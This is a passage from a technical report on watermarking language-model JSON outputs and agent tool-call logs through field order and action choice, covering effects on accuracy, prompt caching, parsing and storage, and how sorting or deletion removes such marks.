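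The standard example is a schema with one field for the model's reasoning and another for its answer. The model can use the reasoning to work out the answer only if the reasoning comes first, because reasoning written afterwards can only justify the answer already given.

Castillo came across this problem by accident. His schema listed `reasoning` before `answer`, but Gemini 1.5 Flash put the fields in alphabetical order, so the answer came first. On three sets of reasoning problems, its accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower than when it answered in ordinary text. Castillo then renamed `answer` to `solution`, which moved it after `reasoning`, and also improved his prompts. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose to 93.0%, close to the 93.7% for ordinary text, and the gap almost closed on a word puzzle too. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, structured output was still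 11 points worse, so field order can't explain the whole gap.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for STAR, a method of prompting a model to reason in a set structure. STAR stopped helping when the model had to state its conclusion first.

Masking tokens is probably not the cause. Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the schema permits that answer. For example, if a model gives a correct one-token answer a probability of 50% and invalid answers a total of 20%, masking the invalid answers raises the correct answer's probability to 62.5%. But the proof assumes that the reasoning comes before the answer. If a permuted schema puts the answer first, the model has to answer without that reasoning.

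Many newer models reason in a separate step before they write any JSON, which should make the field order less important. Anthropic recommends keeping the reasoning in that step and warns that Claude may refuse to fill in a field meant for its reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash had no such step, so Castillo's results may overstate the problem for current models.

There is stronger recent evidence for diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. Cao and colleagues tested two of them on 2,495 tasks from BFCL, a public benchmark for tool calls. They compared the accuracy when the model had to follow the schema's order with the accuracy when it could use any order:

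| Model | Schema order | Any order |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.2 | 72.7% | 81.6% |
| DiffusionGemma | 37.3% | 81.6% |

Every output followed the schema in both cases, so the fixed order made the models write well-formed calls with the wrong content. Cao and colleagues conclude that the fixed order excluded valid outputs that the models were more likely to produce. Models that write from left to right may be less sensitive to field order, but a provider would have to test this before permuting schemas.

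A designer can at least avoid orders that are obviously harmful. Requiring one field to come before another halves the number of possible orders, which reduces the watermark's capacity by one bit. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) describes AutoTuneVis, a system in which a model inspects a chart and recommends better settings. The model's report has seven top-level fields, with two analysis fields deliberately placed before the recommendations. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 1,680 keep both analysis fields before the recommendations. But if an object has only a reasoning field and an answer field, putting the reasoning first leaves only one order, which can't carry a watermark.

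Even among the permitted field orders, some may lead to better answers than others. Customers who pay the same price could then receive answers of different quality because of their watermarks.

### Changing the order afterwards

A gateway that rearranges the finished JSON, as PEMark does, leaves the values as the model wrote them. The main drawback is that it delays streaming. OpenAI lets an application show fields one by one as the model writes them, but a gateway has to hold back each field until every field that comes before it in the new order has arrived.

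With a random order and ten fields of equal length, the gateway must wait for 5.5 fields on average before it can send anything. The Lehmer code partly solves this if the provider uses the schema's order as the baseline instead of alphabetical order. Customer numbers from 0 to 999 then leave the first three of ten fields in place, so the gateway can send those three without delay.

Some outputs can't be marked. A response that reaches its length limit may break off in the middle of the JSON, and a refusal may not follow the schema. The gateway would have to recognise such cases and pass them on unchanged.

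A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also run a gateway of its own. It needs no help from the provider, and it knows which of its users receives each output. It can instead permute the schemas it sends, because the providers promise to follow them. The three options compare as follows:

| Where the mark is set | Whom it can trace | Can the values change? | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
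| Schema, by the company using the model | The company's users | Yes | Works normally |
| Finished JSON, by the provider | The provider's customers | No | Delayed |
| Finished JSON, at the company's gateway | The company's users | No | Delayed |

Reordering the fields of the finished JSON is less likely to reduce accuracy. It also avoids any conflict with the provider's rules, since the company is free to rearrange data it has already received.

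### When another model reads the JSON

A program that looks up `location` by name gets the same value wherever the field appears, but a language model reads the whole object as text, including the order of its fields. Language models often read such output. Google, for example, lists communication between AI agents as one use of structured output, with one agent's output serving as the next one's input.

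In the one direct test among these studies, the order of fields made no noticeable difference. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* reports shuffling the fields in all the JSON that AutoTuneVis gives its model. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each rated the same chart out of 10, three times for each of three shuffles. The average rating changed by at most 0.09 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. In nine full runs with Gemini, the best rating averaged 8.76 with shuffled fields and 8.81 without shuffling.

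This is encouraging for an order watermark, but the test covered only one kind of task. The JSON mostly contained separate measurements, which a model can interpret in any order. Field order could matter more in an object where one field explains another.

The order of rows can matter more. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) examines models that group complete records and write them as nested JSON. The models usually copied the values correctly but put some records in the wrong group. Putting the input records in order sharply reduced these errors. A watermark that scrambled the rows of such a list could therefore make the next model less accurate, even without changing any values.

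*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* also cites a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that models did over 30% worse when the order of a problem's premises didn't match the order of the reasoning. Reordering rows that state separate facts, such as a list of prices, is probably less risky than reordering rows that form an argument or a sequence of events.

Reordering the fields doesn't change their values, but it may change how a model behaves, depending on the task. A provider could check by giving the receiving model the same data in several orders and comparing the results with those from repeat runs in the same order, as in AutoTuneVis.

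### What reordering does to prompt caching

An agent often makes many tool calls in one conversation. After each call, the application usually sends the model the conversation so far, including the earlier calls and their results. To avoid processing all of it again, a provider that uses prompt caching stores its intermediate calculations for the beginning of the prompt and reuses them if the next prompt begins with the same text.

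A prompt cache works only if the reused part of the prompt matches exactly, including the order of JSON fields. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* advises developers to keep the fields of tool calls in a stable order, because some languages, such as Swift and Go, may shuffle them when writing JSON, which breaks the cache. OpenAI likewise requires the whole reused part of the prompt to match, including tool calls and their results.

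A watermark need not cause this problem. Suppose the model writes a call with `location` first and a gateway delivers it with `unit` first. The application sends the call back in the delivered order, and that version is cached. The model's original order was never cached because, as Anthropic explains, a request caches its own content and not the response. Every later request matches the cache as long as the application keeps sending the same version.

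The gateway breaks the cache if it chooses a new order each time an old call passes through it. Suppose a conversation has 20,000 cached tokens, and reordering an early call changes the text right after the first 2,000. On most of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price and writing one costs 1.25 times the normal price. Reading the whole conversation from the cache would cost as much as 2,000 ordinary tokens. After the change, the model has to process the last 18,000 tokens again, which raises the cost to that of 22,700 ordinary tokens, about eleven times as much. A gateway can prevent this by computing the order with a keyed hash, which always gives the same result for the same call.

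Permuting the schema has a different drawback. According to Anthropic, any change to a tool's definition invalidates the entire cache, because the definitions come at the start of the prompt. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* lists changed tool schemas and changed output formats among the causes of a cache miss. Anthropic also has to compile new rules when a schema's structure changes, which delays the first response. It keeps these rules for 24 hours after their last use.

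This would hardly affect a provider that uses one fixed order for each customer, because Anthropic's customers don't share prompt caches. It could affect a company that marks outputs for its own users a lot. Suppose 1,000 users each make one request, and every request begins with the same 10,000 tokens of tool definitions and instructions. With one schema for everyone, OpenAI's model writes these tokens to the cache once and reads them 999 times. With a separate schema order for each user, it writes them 1,000 times, which costs about twelve times as much. If each user makes ten requests while the cache lasts, separate orders cost only about twice as much. Rewriting the finished JSON avoids this extra cost.

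### How many recipients one tool call could distinguish

The examples in the providers' documentation are short. The table applies the factorial formula to some of them and to AutoTuneVis's report:

| Tool call or output | Fields | Recipients that the order can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's time lookup (time zone) | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's flight search (destination, date) | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI's user record (name, username, email) | 3 | 6 |
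| Anthropic's sales enquiry (name, email, plan, demo) | 4 | 24 |
| OpenAI's research paper (title, authors, abstract, keywords) | 4 | 24 |
| AutoTuneVis's report | 7 | 5,040 |

The time lookup cannot carry a mark, and the provider with twenty customers would need a call with at least four arguments, or five to allow for one deletion.

Documentation examples are probably simpler than many real tools. Cao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from tests of a tool that must list every possible set of written fields in advance, which takes much longer for objects with many fields. With a fixed order, the tool could process every schema in BFCL and another benchmark, ComplexFuncBench. When any order was allowed, it failed within the time limit on 14–29% of the BFCL schemas and 86–90% of the ComplexFuncBench schemas. Many ComplexFuncBench schemas therefore probably have considerably more fields,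 though the failure rates don't show how many. OpenAI accepts schemas with up to 5,000 fields in total and ten levels of nesting.

A model may leave out most of a tool's optional arguments, so a call can contain fewer fields than the tool's definition. Each omission leaves fewer fields to reorder and so less room for a watermark. OpenAI's structured outputs prevent this by requiring all fields.

Nested objects allow more possible field orders. AutoTuneVis's report contains one inner object with three fields, one with two, and a list of recommendations with six fields each. A schema describes the recommendations only once, so a permuted schema gives all of them the same order. The total is 5,040 × 6 × 2 × 720, or about 43.5 million combinations. A gateway that rewrites the finished JSON can give each recommendation its own order. With three recommendations, the total rises to about 22.6 trillion.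 But if someone copies only one recommendation, only 720 orders are possible.

Lists can also carry part of the watermark if the order of their items has no meaning. OpenAI's sample record of a research paper has six keywords, which a gateway could arrange in 720 ways. Combined with the 24 possible orders of the record's four fields, this gives 17,280 arrangements. The record also lists three authors, but the gateway should not reorder them because author order often reflects who contributed most.

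An agent's log can carry more watermark information than a single call. Even calls with only two arguments can together carry a usable watermark if the gateway varies the argument order from call to call and someone leaks enough of the calls.

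## Does the order survive parsing, storage and deliberate sorting?

Field order survives as long as people and programs handle a response as text, but it is often lost once a program loads the fields into its own data structure.

Suppose the provider numbers its twenty customers from 0 to 19 and marks a five-field company record with the Lehmer code, using alphabetical order as the baseline. Customer 15 receives this:

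`{"city": "Oslo", "phone": "555 0142", "name": "Nordlys", "postcode": "0150", "founded": 1998}`

Bray notes that parsers differ in whether they let a program see the order of an object's fields. Customer 15's software may therefore keep, discard or replace this order and still follow the JSON standard. ECMA-404, another JSON standard, dropped the statement that objects are unordered. A message in *Response to Statement from W3C TAG*, a thread on es-discuss, the mailing list for JavaScript's design, explains that fields appear in some order in the text, and that whoever interprets the object decides whether the order means anything.

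### From text to a program and back

A Python program normally reads a JSON object into a dictionary, which stores each value under its name. Python's JSON library keeps the order of the fields by default when reading and writing, according to its documentation, *json*. Before version 3.7, dictionaries did not guarantee any order, so the fields usually came out scrambled, as Python's *Clarify JSON ordering guarantees* (2019) explains. JavaScript's standard function for writing JSON also keeps the order in which the program created or received the fields, as Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman note in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*.

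Go, a language common in web services, does not keep the order in which JSON fields arrive when it stores them in a map or a struct and writes them out again. A map is similar to a Python dictionary, and Go sorts its names when writing it as JSON. A struct is a typed object whose fields the programmer declares in advance. In golang-nuts' *Deterministic json.Marshal result* (2015), Ugorji Nwoke explains that the library writes a struct's fields in their declared order. Users have asked for a way to keep the original order, and one issue about Go's *encoding/json* is titled "no way to preserve the order of map keys".

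Go 1.27 introduced a second version of Go's JSON library, according to the *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*. The design discussion in Go's *encoding/json/v2* proposes writing maps in no fixed order by default, because sorting takes time and prevents the program from sending fields as it goes. Programmers who want a repeatable order can turn on the `Deterministic` option. If all 120 orders of customer 15's record were equally likely, whole-order decoding would point to one of the other 19 customers about 16% of the time. With several records, the provider could at least notice that their orders disagree.

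Java programs often use typed objects too. Deleuze (2025), in *Introducing Jackson 3 support in Spring*, calls Jackson by far the most used JSON library on Java's platform. Jackson 3 writes the fields of typed objects in alphabetical order by default, and Spring Boot 4, a framework for building Java applications, uses Jackson 3 by default. Spring AI, which connects these applications to language models, was due to support it in the first half of 2026. Programmers can restore the old settings, but a typed object still doesn't record the order in which its fields arrived.

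Typed objects are therefore a particular problem for a provider that publishes its own software library for customers. If the library defines a class for company records, all twenty customers may write the fields in the same order, whatever order the gateway used.

### In a database

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has two column types for JSON. The `json` type stores an exact copy of the text, including the field order. The `jsonb` type converts the text into a binary form that is faster to search but discards the order. PostgreSQL's *JSON Types* recommends `jsonb` for most applications unless they have special needs, such as old software that relies on field order.

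The `jsonb` type sorts field names from shortest to longest, and alphabetically when lengths are equal. The next table shows what whole-order decoding would read from customer 15's record after different kinds of handling. The struct in the last row declares its fields in an order chosen for the example.

| Handling | Order of the fields afterwards | Number read |
|---|---|---|
| Copied as text | city, phone, name, postcode, founded | 15 |
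| Python with default settings | city, phone, name, postcode, founded | 15 |
| PostgreSQL `json` | city, phone, name, postcode, founded | 15 |
| PostgreSQL `jsonb` | city, name, phone, founded, postcode | 8 |
| Go map (first version) or Jackson 3 | city, founded, name, phone, postcode | 0 |
| Go struct | name, city, postcode, phone, founded | 53 |

Customers 0 and 8 would therefore be suspected whenever anyone leaked a record from one of these programs. The provider can prevent this by leaving both numbers unassigned. If fields may also be missing, it can treat any copy in alphabetical or `jsonb` order as unreadable. This rule would rarely discard a genuine mark, because eight fields in a random order are alphabetical only once in 40,320 times.

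The `jsonb` order can be weak evidence of a leak's source. If only three of the twenty customers use PostgreSQL, a leaked record with its field names sorted by length makes those three somewhat more likely sources. But someone else may have stored the record in PostgreSQL after the leak.

### In a spreadsheet or a report

An export to a spreadsheet usually turns each field name into a column heading. The columns can keep the marked order, but the table has only one column order for all its records. That loses nothing if the provider always uses the same order for a customer. If the order varies between records, the export program has to use one, perhaps the first record's, and the evidence in the others is lost.

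Pasting the JSON into a report as a block of text preserves the whole mark. A screenshot does too, because it shows the names in their original order. But in a sentence such as "Nordlys, an Oslo company founded in 1998", the writer has chosen the order. The provider may recognise the three values, but their order is no evidence of which customer received them.

### When someone signs the record

Programs also sort fields to support digital signatures. A signature depends on the exact text, so rearranging two fields would normally make it invalid. Canonicalisation avoids this by rewriting the data into one standard form before anyone computes or checks the signature. The scheme by Rundgren and colleagues removes spaces between the parts of the text, writes numbers uniformly and sorts fields by name, including in nested objects.

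However, only the copy used for the signature has to be in this form. The record itself can travel in its original order, which Rundgren and colleagues regard as the main advantage of canonicalisation. The provider could therefore sign the company record once and send it to twenty customers in twenty orders. The same signature would be valid for all of them, even if a leaker sorted the fields.

The sorted form is also valid JSON, so a customer may store it or pass it on, but Rundgren and colleagues consider sorted records less clear for a developer or support worker in some cases, which is a reason not to. In their example, sorting changes the fields of an address record from name, address, city, zip and state to address, city, name, state and zip.

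The provider could instead sign the exact text sent to each customer. JSON Web Signature, an older standard, does this by first encoding the data as a fixed string of characters. A leaker who wanted to prove that the record was genuine would then have to keep its order. But the twenty signatures would also differ, so the signature would identify the leaker even without the order.

### Lists keep their order longer

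All the tools above may rearrange the fields of an object, but they leave the items of an array in place. Bray defines an array as ordered, and Rundgren and colleagues sort the fields of every object inside an array but forbid any change to the order of the array's items. PostgreSQL ignores order when it tests whether one `jsonb` array contains another, but programs can still fetch an item by its position.

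A mark in the order of a list can therefore outlast one in the order of fields. Suppose the company record also has a list of eight product categories. Storing the record as `jsonb` destroys the field-order mark but preserves the order of the categories, which can be arranged in 40,320 ways. If the provider gave each customer a random order, the expected number of innocent customers who match would be 0.0005.

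This works only for lists whose order has no meaning, which rules out rankings and timelines such as a log of tool calls. The JSON alone doesn't show whether a list's order matters. One of Bray's examples contains a list of four identification numbers, with nothing to indicate whether the first one is special.

Some timelines leave a little room for reordering. If a list of twelve deliveries covers three dates, with four deliveries on each, the provider can rearrange those that share a date. This gives 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 possible orders, compared with about 479 million for twelve items without dates. This only works if the order of deliveries within a day doesn't matter.

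A list's order is also no longer guaranteed when someone turns the list into a database table. A program that stores the whole array as one `jsonb` value keeps the positions, but one that stores each item as a separate row must save the positions in an extra column to be sure of restoring the sequence.

### Sorting on purpose

A leaker who wants to remove the field-order mark from a record can do so with one line of Python:

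`json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True)`

An attacker who sorts the output needs neither the secret key nor another customer's copy, and he keeps every name and value. Other attacks have more drawbacks for him. Halder and colleagues warn that rounding numbers to remove a mark in the values may make the data useless, and they note that a collusion attack requires copies from several customers.

This command also sorts nested objects, but it doesn't sort lists, so the leaker has to sort those separately. The provider can only mark lists whose order doesn't matter, such as the product categories, so the leaker can sort any marked list without damaging the data. He may have to leave a ranking in its original order, but its order wouldn't contain a mark.

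Sorting rows by a column can leave part of a mark intact if many rows have the same value in that column. Many programs use a stable sort, which keeps tied rows in their existing order. Suppose a table lists 1,000 suppliers, 20 from each of 50 countries. After a stable sort by country, the order within each country can still hold about 3,050 of the original 8,500 bits. Relative-order detection could test each country separately and easily identify the customer. Sorting by a column without ties, such as the serial number, removes the whole mark. Sorting a JSON object's fields by name also removes any mark in their order, because each name should occur only once in an object.

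### Why nothing remains to be read

Let M be the number of the customer who leaked the record, and Y the order of the fields in the leaked copy. If the leaker sorts all the fields, Y is the same alphabetical order s whatever order he received. For every customer m,

P(Y = s | M = m) = 1.

Seeing s therefore doesn't make any customer more or less likely to be the source. If each of the twenty had a 5% chance before the provider looked at the order, each still has a 5% chance afterwards. The provider needs log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 bits of information to identify the customer, and the order provides none.

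A random shuffle has the same effect. Information theorists use the term "permutation channel" for a system that shuffles the symbols it transmits. Kovačević and Tan (2016), in *Codes in the Space of Multisets*, give the example of a network whose packets take different routes and arrive in an unpredictable order. The shuffle makes every arrangement equally likely, whatever order the sender chose, so they conclude that information in the order is "irretrievably lost". Sorting produces a single arrangement, which doesn't depend on the sender's choice either.

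Deletion is a weaker attack because the surviving fields keep their relative order. For a record of ten fields, the figures are:

| What the leaker does | Fields he keeps | Most the order can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 21.8 bits |
| Deletes four fields | 6 | 9.5 bits |
| Deletes eight fields | 2 | 1 bit |
| Sorts all the fields | 10 | 0 bits |

A leaker who relies on deletion has to give up nine of the ten fields to achieve what sorting does for free.

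### Why error correction cannot help

An error-correcting code works only if its orders remain different after the expected damage. Sorting puts them all into the same order, so a code that survives sorting can contain only one order, which isn't enough for a provider to distinguish customers.

The bound that Farnoud and colleagues proved for deletions gives the same answer. If only one of ten fields survives, the code can have at most (10 − 9)! = 1 order. Repeating the mark across a thousand records doesn't help either, because sorting removes it from every record.

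Makur (2020), in *Coding Theorems for Noisy Permutation Channels*, describes the usual remedy, which is to put the information into something that the shuffle can't change. A shuffle preserves only the multiset, meaning which symbols the sender used and how often. A hundred bits in a fixed order can distinguish 2^100 messages, but after a shuffle only the number of ones matters, and that has 101 possible values. An order watermark can't use even this smaller capacity, because every customer receives the same fields with the same values.

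To use the remedy, the provider would have to send different data to different customers. Suppose a record has twelve optional fields and each customer receives a different six. There are 924 such selections, and sorting leaves them unchanged. Error correction also becomes useful again. Kovačević and Tan prove that a code of this kind can correct h deletions exactly when its messages are more than h apart. Here, that means each of any two customers' selections must contain more than h fields that the other lacks, so at least two to survive one deletion. But each customer would lose half of the optional data, whereas an order watermark leaves the data complete.

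Networks often add a sequence number to each packet so that the receiver can restore the original order. Kovačević and Tan call this indexing and show that it is less efficient than the best multiset codes in some cases. Indexing has a more basic flaw as a watermark, because if the provider numbered every row of a list, a leaker could see the numbers and delete them before sorting the rows.

### Leakers who don't know about the mark

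The strongest argument for the provider is that many leakers won't sort anything. Someone who copies a response from a log or forwards a file may not know that the order contains a mark. An employee who posts one record to embarrass a supplier has little reason to run it through a program first.

The software documentation partly supports this reply. Copying text, Python's default settings, JavaScript's standard function and PostgreSQL's `json` type all preserve field order. Rundgren and colleagues' address record also suggests that people may prefer the original order when they read the data themselves.

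But the same documentation shows that the mark can disappear even when nobody is trying to remove it. Python's documentation recommends sorted names for regression tests, which compare a program's output from one day to the next. PostgreSQL's recommends `jsonb` for most applications, and Deleuze describes a change that makes alphabetical order the default for many Java services. A leaker who takes records from such a system removes the mark without knowing it existed. How often the mark survives in practice depends on where leakers get their copies, which we can't learn from documentation.

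The reply also depends on keeping the method secret. Halder and colleagues require a watermark to remain secure when everyone knows the method and only private values, such as the secret key, are protected. A secret key can stop a leaker from reading an order watermark or forging another customer's, but it can't stop him from sorting the fields.

A provider could try to keep the whole scheme secret, but if it publicly accuses a customer, it will probably have to explain how it identified the customer. Every other customer would then know to sort the fields.

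## How do watermarks for AI agents mark tool calls, and do they survive deletion?

Most watermarks for AI agents are embedded in the agent's choice of actions rather than in how it writes the tool calls. Some survive heavy deletion, but usually only if the verifier can combine evidence from many tasks.

An agent works through a task by calling tools one after another. Its log, or trajectory, alternates between the agent's actions and the results the tools return, called observations.

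### Why the wording of a tool call is a poor place for a mark

The usual watermark for AI-written text uses a secret key to select part of the vocabulary as the model writes, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose tokens from that part. Someone with the key can later count how often it did.

This only works if the model has a choice of tokens, and it has very little choice in a tool call. In the weather call, the schema fixes the field names and the user's question fixes the city, so the model can choose only the unit. A watermark that pushed it from Fahrenheit to Celsius would change the answer. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured this lack of choice in agents that write their actions as code. The model was most uncertain at the start of each action, when it was deciding what to do, and became more certain as it wrote the rest.

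The tokens may also never reach the log. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Alice bookmarking a post with the tag #TravelInspiration, which a log may reduce to the actions "bookmarking" and "tagging". In a survey from *On Protecting Agentic Systems' Intellectual Property via Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 24 of 29 commercial agent platforms showed only the final actions, as cited in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026).

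Token watermarks suit an agent's prose better than its tool calls. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, use one to identify which of several agents wrote each part of a text after the logs are gone. The scheme in *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) fixes the tool's name and arguments first, then marks only the sentence that accompanies the call. Both marks are lost if someone leaks the call without the surrounding text.

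### A race between actions

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a dispute between an agent's developer and a reseller who passes the agent off as his own. The reseller keeps the logs, so he can edit them before anyone checks. If the developer signed the logs, the reseller could remove the signature. TRACE therefore puts two marks into the contents of the logs.

The first mark is in the choice of action. At each step, the software does the following:

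1. It gets the agent's probability p for each available action.
2. It computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each action by hashing the secret key, the names of the actions recorded in the previous step, and the name of the action itself.
3. It computes a time for each action, −ln(r)/p.
4. It picks the action with the shortest time.

Suppose an agent can either search the web or read a file:

| Action | Probability p | Keyed number r | Time −ln(r)/p |
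|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Read a file | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

Here the agent reads the file, although a search was more likely. With other keyed numbers, the agent would often search instead. For a random r, −ln(r) averages 1, so dividing it by each action's probability gives an average time of 1/0.7 = 1.43 for the search and 1/0.3 = 3.33 for the file. These times behave like waiting times for random events with rates of 0.7 and 0.3, so the search has the shorter time in exactly 70% of cases. The watermark therefore doesn't change how often the agent takes each action.

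It does leave a trace, because the winning action tends to have a high keyed number. The detector recomputes r for each action in the log and gives it a score of −ln(1 − r). Without a watermark, this score averages 1. In the example it is −ln(0.2) = 1.61, and over many marked decisions with the same two probabilities it would average 1.45. For n decisions, the detector calculates:

z = (sum of the scores − n) / √n

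In an unmarked log, z averages about 0, and Gao and colleagues treat a value above 2 as a detection. With an average score of 1.45, z would reach 2 after about 20 decisions. If the agent were 99% sure of one action each time, the average score would be only 1.05, and detection would take about 1,700 decisions. If the agent were completely certain each time, its choices would carry no mark. Gao and colleagues prove that the average score exceeds 1 by at least half the decision's entropy, a measure of the agent's uncertainty.

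### A second mark in the number of records

TRACE's second mark is in the number of records in each step. An action normally has one observation. The software hashes a second secret key with the task's identifier and the step's position to get the equivalent of a coin toss. Depending on the result, it leaves the step unchanged or adds a record that repeats known information and calls no tool.

The detector then counts the steps that have the expected number of records. In a marked log every step matches, while in an unmarked log about half match by chance. An unmarked log with 30 steps has about a one in a billion chance of matching at every step. The disadvantage is that the log gets longer, by 11 to 12 records for a typical household task in the tests below.

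These marks show only that the developer's agent produced the log. In principle, a developer could give each customer separate secret keys and test a leaked log against all of them, but Gao and colleagues did not try this.

### What deletion and rewriting did to the two marks

Gao and colleagues tested TRACE with GPT-5.4-mini on two benchmarks. ToolBench, which uses real web tools, has only about 1.4 usable decisions (those with at least two options) per task. ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, has 23 to 25 decisions per task. On ALFWorld's standard tasks, the agent succeeded 83.6% of the time with TRACE, 82.4% without a watermark, and 74.3% with a simpler watermark that makes some actions more likely.

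At a 1% false-alarm rate, each mark was detectable in 85–94% of single ALFWorld logs but only 8% of single ToolBench logs. Combining ten ToolBench logs raised detection to 62% for the first mark and 100% for the second.

For the attacks, they combined about 120 ToolBench tasks. They deleted observations at random, or had an AI model replace recorded actions with other plausible ones. The table shows z for each mark:

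| Attack | Choice of action | Number of records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.34 | 14.34 |
| 70% of observations deleted | 4.06 | below 2 |
| Every action replaced | −3.51 | 14.34 |

The first mark survives deletion because each keyed number depends only on the previous step. A missing record can change the numbers for the next decision, but not for any later one. Deletion quickly spoils the second mark because it changes the number of records.

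Replacing actions has the opposite effect. The number of records stays the same, so the second mark is unaffected. But each replacement is an action the watermark didn't choose, and those actions tend to have low keyed numbers. In the example, changing "read a file" to "search the web" lowers the score from 1.61 to 0.69. This makes z negative, and adding more logs would make it more negative.

An attacker can defeat both marks by combining deletion and replacement, but this badly damages the log. In the tests, both marks scored below 2 only when the researchers deleted 70% of the observations and replaced at least 60% of the actions, or deleted half of the observations and replaced 80% of the actions.

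Gao and colleagues define "deletion" narrowly, as removing observations while keeping the agent's decisions. They can assume the decisions are kept because the developer's service carried out the actions and has its own record of them. Someone who leaks a log can delete whole tool calls, which the paper's proofs don't cover. This would damage the second mark most, because one missing call changes the position of every later step.

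The published scores suggest that the experiment was harsher than this definition. Gao and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' scheme, AgentMark, under the same attack, and its z fell from 15.85 to 8.67 at 70% deletion. Such a score normally grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so losing 70% of them would reduce it to 15.85 × √0.3, or 8.68. The results at lower deletion rates also fit this pattern closely. Decisions that lost all their observations therefore probably dropped out of the count as well. If so, TRACE's first mark also survived the loss of many decisions, but this is an inference from the scores.

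An and colleagues deleted the actions themselves, up to half of them. Their scheme, SeqWM, uses the previous three actions to determine which actions to make more likely next. Deleting one action can therefore spoil at most four comparisons during detection, its own and those for the next three actions. Detection was nearly perfect at low deletion rates and declined gradually as the rate rose.

### Keys from position and keys from content

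All these schemes need a step key, which the verifier can recompute for each step from the secret key and some information in the log. If that information is the step's position, deleting one step gives all the later ones the wrong key. If it is the step's content, rewriting the content changes the key. Gao and colleagues conclude that no single choice can withstand both attacks, which is why TRACE has two marks.

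Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compared several choices on the same 50 ALFWorld logs. They either renumbered the steps or erased 30% of them, and then measured how often the verifier could still recompute the right key:

| Step key computed from | Steps renumbered | 30% of steps erased |
|---|---|---|
| Step number written in the log | 0% | 100% |
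| Previous action | 100% | 70.5% |
| Previous three actions | 100% | 36.0% |
| Session identifier and the general meaning of the last three observations | 100% | 67.7% |

A key based on the previous action works if that action remains, which happens about 70% of the time. A key based on three actions works only if all three remain, which happens about 34% of the time (0.7³). The fourth key uses three observations but works much more often, probably because it sorts observations into only four broad types, so a neighbouring observation often has the same type as the missing one.

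The first row shows that a step's position can survive deletion if the log records it. A step labelled 7 keeps that label after someone removes step 3. But the steps are easy to renumber, and a verifier who has to count them will get the wrong position for every step after the first deleted one.

### What this means for field order

Relative-order detection derives its key from content, specifically each field's own name. Deletion affects it even less than TRACE's first mark, because no field's hash depends on its neighbours. PEMark depends on both position and content, so deleting or renaming a field can give a wrong number.

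No choice of key protects an order watermark from sorting. TRACE handles rewriting by placing a second mark in something that rewriting does not change. An order watermark would likewise need a second mark outside the order, for example in the choice of optional fields.

Sorting the fields inside each record should not affect TRACE, because its marks depend on the names of the actions and the number of records, not on the order of a call's arguments. Sorting would change the hash only if a developer hashed the whole JSON text of a call instead of the tool's name. Putting the JSON into a standard form before hashing it would prevent this.

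AgentMark may be more sensitive to sorting. Its step key can include the observation, which is often JSON from a server. If the software hashes that text as is, sorting the fields changes the key for that step even though the values stay the same. Again, converting the JSON to a standard form before hashing would solve the problem.

A developer could also combine the two approaches, using TRACE for the choice of tool and field order for the arguments. Field order might identify the customer from a single leaked call with many arguments, which would give TRACE only one decision. TRACE would still work on a long log if someone sorted the fields. Nobody in these studies tested this combination.

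### How the other schemes compare

*Agent Guide* (2025) describes one of the first watermarks for agents' behaviour. The table compares it with AgentMark, AgentWM (Wang, Li and colleagues), ActHook (Meng and colleagues) and the session-bound AgentAnchor (Rahaman and colleagues).

| Scheme | What it marks | Purpose | If steps are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Guide | The type of action, such as liking or bookmarking a post | Tracing an agent's activity | Fails after a few deletions |
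| AgentMark | The choice of tool or subgoal | Putting an identifier into the log | Works if enough steps remain |
| AgentWM | The choice between equivalent series of tool calls | Recognising a model trained to imitate the agent | The test is on the imitating model, not the log |
| ActHook | Extra, harmless actions | Recognising a model trained on stolen logs | The test is on the trained model, not the log |
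| AgentAnchor | The choice of action | Identifying the agent's owner and preventing forgery | Usually needs several logs |

The result for Agent Guide comes from An and colleagues, who explain that its step key is the step number. Even with complete logs, Agent Guide did not reach the 1% significance level in any of the nine combinations of model and benchmark they tested, so their tests give little evidence of how much deletion would harm a version that works.

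AgentMark is the most useful of these schemes for tracing a leak, because its identifier could be a customer's number. The choice of action at each step carries a few bits or none. Each bit shows whether a random selection of the identifier's bits contains an odd or even number of ones, which gives the verifier an equation. The verifier can recover the identifier from any large enough set of these equations, so it doesn't matter which steps are missing.

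A 20-bit identifier can distinguish about a million customers. The verifier can recover it with at least 99.9% probability if 30 bits survive deletion. ToolBench tasks carried an average of 4.9 bits each, so the verifier would need about six complete tasks, or twelve if half the steps were missing.

AgentMark relies on the observations staying the same. When Huang and colleagues reworded them, the share of steps with the correct bits fell from 100% to 17%. In tests by Gao and colleagues, replacing every recorded action reduced the share of correct bits to 34%, which is worse than guessing.

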